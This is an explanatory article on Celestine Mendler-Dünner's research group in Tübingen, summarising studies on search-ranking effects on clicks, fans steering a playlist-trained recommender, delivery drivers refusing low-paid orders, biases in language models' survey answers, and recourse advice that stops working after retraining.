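The survey doesn't settle who should choose the goals. Someone has to decide which errors count as losses and which changes in people's lives to measure before the mathematics can be used to compare models. For decisions with serious consequences, such as credit and bail, *When Predictions Shape Reality* takes a position close to De Unánue and Sobrino's. It recommends that institutions put governance before automation and redesign a harmful model instead of just retraining it.

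## What has she done and said as a group leader in Tübingen?

Most of the early work on performative prediction consisted of theorems and simulations. In Tübingen, Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors looked for evidence from real systems. They recorded clicks on search pages, experimented on a streaming company's recommendation model, used pay reports from delivery drivers, and asked 43 language models census questions.

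### The Algorithms and Society group

Her group set out to build theoretical and practical tools for responsible and reliable machine learning in a social context. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Algorithms and Society* lists the group's research areas as learning and optimization in changing environments, economic incentives and strategic behavior, algorithmic decisions in digital economies and labor markets, the role of AI in social science, and connections to law and policy. The institute names research scientist Coco Koban and doctoral student Patrik Wolf as the group's other members. The group moved with her to ETH Zurich in September 2026.

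Mendler-Dünner wrote three of the four main empirical studies with Hardt, who had hosted her at Berkeley. Her other co-authors included Gabriele Carovano of the Italian Competition Authority and Joachim Baumann of the University of Zurich, who contributed while at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Neither Koban nor Wolf co-wrote any of the four.

### How a search page's layout changes clicks

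In 2017 the European Commission fined Alphabet, Google's parent company, 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The company appealed, arguing in part that the Commission's data analysis was flawed, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended on how many clicks a website loses when a search engine moves it down. Google can test this itself, but outsiders can't because they don't control its algorithm.

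In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) got around this with Powermeter, a browser extension that rearranges the results on the user's computer. Whenever a participant searched on Google, Powermeter hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose one of seven versions at random and displayed it. One version was the original page, and three swapped two of the top three results. The other three hid shopping boxes or ads, and one of these also swapped results. In a trial run, users gave no sign of noticing the changes. The extension recorded the position of each click, but not the search terms or the websites people visited.

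From September 2023 to January 2024, the researchers collected 56,971 clicks from 85 people. They kept 45,625 after removing each person's first four days and pages that the extension could not reliably rearrange. These are the results for Google:

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks the top result lost |
|---|---|
| Moved from first to second place | 44% |
| Moved from first to third place | about 63% |
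| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Shopping box and ads added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, and moved down one place | 53% |
| Shopping box and ads added, and moved down one place | 66% |

The first two rows cover all Google searches, and the other four cover only those for which Google normally displays a shopping box. Google's top result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when it was moved to second, a relative drop of 44 percent. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, but Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than the results that replaced it, so relevance matters as well as position.

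These figures put a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks. By moving a result down two places, Google can take away at least 27 of every 100 clicks.

Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors also estimated how this could affect a price-comparison site. Suppose 80 percent of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive while it is among the top two results. If Google can divert about 53 percent of these clicks, somewhat less than the largest effect in the table, it controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent of the site's traffic. The Commission had found shares of up to 82 percent, so the 80 percent is realistic, but the 70 percent is an assumption.

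The basic effect of position is well supported, because the experiment assigned the versions at random and the Commission had reported a similar loss in Britain for a move of two places. The exact figures are less certain, because the researchers personally recruited the participants, who do not represent the public. The 66 percent figure is even less certain, because only 3.2 percent of the clicks came from pages with a shopping box, at most about 1,800 clicks across seven versions. The position effect appeared even larger on Bing, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches.

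The experiment also measured brief changes that users didn't notice. If Google permanently put worse results at the top, people might learn to look further down or switch to another search engine. The Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. A large effect also doesn't prove that a firm has harmed anyone or broken the law. The researchers say it is still an open question how to use such measurements within existing competition law.

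### Promoting a song through playlists

Fans of a little-known musician have a little influence over what streaming services recommend, because these services train their models on users' playlists. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether a group of fans could get a new song recommended by adding it once to each of their playlists. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers, and trained it on 980,000 playlists that American Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017.

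The model learns which songs tend to follow which, and recommends only the best matches for a given playlist. A song just below the cutoff gets no recommendations at all, so fans gain nothing by spreading their effort too thinly. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner proposed two ways to concentrate it:

- Each fan puts the song right after the rarest song in the playlist. Few other playlists contain that rare song, so even one placement can strongly affect what the model learns to recommend after it.
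- The fans find the most common song across their playlists and put the new song right before it. The songs that lead up to a hit tend to be similar, so the placements reinforce each other.

To compare the strategies, the researchers calculated the amplification:

amplification = share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song / share of playlists the fans control

With 0.02 percent of the playlists, or about 200, random placement had no effect, while placement after the rarest song gave an amplification of about 23. With 0.2 percent, random placement gave an amplification of about 4 and placement after the rarest song about 11. Placement before a common song began to work at about 0.1 percent and reached an amplification of 10 at 2 percent. Always putting the song in the same position, such as first or fourth, did almost nothing.

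An amplification of 23 is a small effect in absolute terms when the group has only 0.02 percent of the playlists, because the model then recommends the song for about one playlist in 220. The larger group, with 2 percent of the playlists, reached about one in five. The paper's most striking figure is that a song can get 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that is equally common in the training data, but the model hardly ever recommends those average songs.

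To use the first strategy, fans need to know which songs are rare on the whole platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from Spotify's public stream counts for 2024. A group with 1 percent of the playlists achieved over 85 percent of the full effect, even though the playlists were at least six years older than the counts.

The strategies did little damage to other recommendations. Even when the fans controlled more than 3 percent of the playlists, the new song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15 percent of the cases where the model recommended it. The losses affected songs at all levels of popularity.

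No real listener heard the song because of the experiment. In one illustration, an amplification of 25 raises an artist's income from $40 to $1,000, but this assumes that streams increase in proportion to recommendations. The experiment also had only one group of fans and a platform that took no countermeasures. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), the success rate of a group that succeeded almost every time on its own could fall to nearly 25 percent when another group acted at the same time. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists, or anyone who controls many playlists, could use the same methods for their own benefit.

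### Drivers who refuse low-paid orders

In 2019 Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered food for DoorDash, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed the app offered refused orders to other drivers for slightly more money, and urged drivers to refuse anything below 7 dollars. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied when this pays off, using a simplified market in which the platform follows a fixed rule and does not learn from data.

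In their main simulations, one order arrives every minute, starts at 4 dollars and goes to a random idle driver. Each refusal adds 25 cents, and the platform again picks an idle driver at random. Members of the campaign wait for 7 dollars, while other drivers accept any offer. It takes 12 refusals to get from 4 to 7 dollars, so a member delivers an order only if the platform picks members 13 times in a row. If q is the members' share of the idle drivers, then:

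chance that a member gets the order = q¹³

If half of the idle drivers are members, this is about one in 8,000. Even if 90 percent are members, they get only a quarter of the orders. The other drivers get the rest, at an average of about $5.14 instead of $4, because of the members' refusals.

When drivers are scarce, the members do much better. A delivery takes 30 minutes, so 30 drivers are just enough to handle one order a minute. With no more drivers than that, nobody else is free to take a refused order, and it goes back to the same driver until the pay reaches 7 dollars. Members then earn 3 dollars more per delivery than other drivers, which at two deliveries an hour is 6 dollars more an hour.

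Sigg and her co-authors proved that the campaign, whatever its size, raises the average earnings of all drivers in this market. But the gains may go to those who don't take part. When there are more drivers than the orders require, joining pays only if the surplus is small and the campaign is large. The researchers therefore suggest that members work in shifts. If 40 of 50 drivers are members and only half of them work at any one time, 30 drivers remain on the road, just enough for the orders. Shifts helped large groups in the simulations, but they need far more coordination than refusing orders.

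The study does not show that the strategy works at DoorDash. The company's rule is not public, and the researchers had to guess the number of orders per hour. In the simplified market, drivers lose no time by refusing orders, and the platform never changes its rule. A real company could reward drivers who accept more orders, or keep hiring new ones who accept low pay.

The researchers cite a test by drivers in a Facebook group, who earned $12.41 an hour before expenses when they accepted every order and $21.15 when they were selective. But a driver can earn more by choosing better orders even if nobody else joins in, so the test is weak evidence for collective action.

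Sigg and colleagues also collected 30 documented cases in which people had worked together to try to influence algorithms. In one, drivers for Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery service, hung phones in trees to get an advantage in job offers that depended on location.

### Whose answers do language models give?

Social scientists have begun to ask language models survey questions, either to find out whose opinions the models reflect or to replace human respondents. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) examined whether the answers mean what researchers take them to mean. They asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

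A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers followed the usual method and treated the probabilities of the answer labels as shares of a population. If a model gave "A" a probability of 70 percent and "B" 30 percent, they counted 70 percent of the population as choosing A.

All the models had a substantial bias toward the letter A, whatever answer it labeled, and the bias was strongest in small models. If the answers to the question about sex were listed in the opposite order, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could appear to represent a population with far too many women.

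To remove this bias, the researchers asked each question with the answers in different orders and averaged the results. Models trained only to continue text then split their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. For example, most people say no when asked if they have given birth in the past year, but these models gave yes and no almost equal weight.

Models further trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

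This creates a problem for studies of which group a model represents best. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10. A model whose answers always split 50 to 50 will seem to represent the first group better, even if it has learned nothing about either.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys with thousands of questions. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and her co-authors had reported that untuned models best matched Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. These groups' answers were closer to an even split than those of other groups in the same category.

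The finding concerns one method of questioning and does not show that language models are free of political or social bias. A model may express consistent opinions in conversation even if its multiple-choice probabilities are uninformative. The newest models in the study were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so it also doesn't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would answer.

### Advice that stops working

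Mendler-Dünner returned to lending and similar decisions in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), which she wrote with Gunnar König, Ulrike von Luxburg and two others. A recourse explanation tells a rejected applicant what to change to be accepted. The researchers found that applicants can follow this advice and still be rejected, because their actions change the data and therefore the model later used to assess them.

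In a hypothetical example, a bank's model predicts that people with savings accounts will usually repay their loans, so the bank advises rejected applicants to open one. Many do, but they become no more likely to repay. When the bank retrains its model, the new version gives savings accounts little weight, and the bank rejects the applicants again.

The researchers advise against two standard types of explanation that aim only to change the model's decision. Advice that improves the applicant's real prospects, such as to pay off a debt, can remain valid under a wide range of conditions, though the researchers have not yet worked out the full range. They also note that an institution could use such advice to steer applicants toward its own goals.

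ML Anthology's list of her publications, *Mendler-Dünner, Celestine*, includes a second paper from the same 2025 conference, *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, which she wrote with Haiqing Zhu and Tijana Zrnic. That December she and five others organized *Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), a one-day NeurIPS workshop on the subject she had helped found two years earlier.

### Her public statements

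She stated her purpose most clearly in ELLIS's *Spotlight on Celestine Mendler-Dünner* (2025), a short profile in a campaign about women in the network: "I aim to establish scientific foundations that center society in the study of AI." She wanted these foundations to support the design of systems, "policy guardrails" and community efforts, with the broader goal of a healthy AI ecosystem. Her research fits this description, since the advice on recourse is for institutions that design systems, the search experiment is for regulators, and the playlist and delivery studies are for groups of users and workers.

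She gave an interview for Cyber Valley's *2022* (2026), part of a series marking ten years of the AI research alliance in Baden-Württemberg. She said that the freedom to do research without immediate economic value let her and her colleagues put social values at the center of their work. She also said that the ELLIS Institute had given her a strong reason to continue her career in Europe. Asked how the institute supported AI "aligned with social values", she spoke of building technical foundations for social questions and did not say which values AI should follow.

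In a 2024 podcast interview, she discussed how predictions influence everyday life. According to a summary by Cyber Valley, which produced the interview, she discussed music streaming, recommendations and Google Maps, asked whether predictions only describe outcomes or also shape them, and talked about cases where practical results differ from theoretical predictions.

Institutions have sometimes described her and her work in their own words rather than hers. In its farewell notice, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen summarized her work by writing that machine learning "is never just a technical system". It also called the early work at the institute "demanding", a word she did not use in the Cyber Valley interview, where she called it "very enjoyable". The Swiss government, announcing her professorship, wrote that she studies how AI can be "reconciled with social values".

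In the ELLIS profile and the Cyber Valley interview, she does not comment on catastrophic risks from AI or on any particular AI law.
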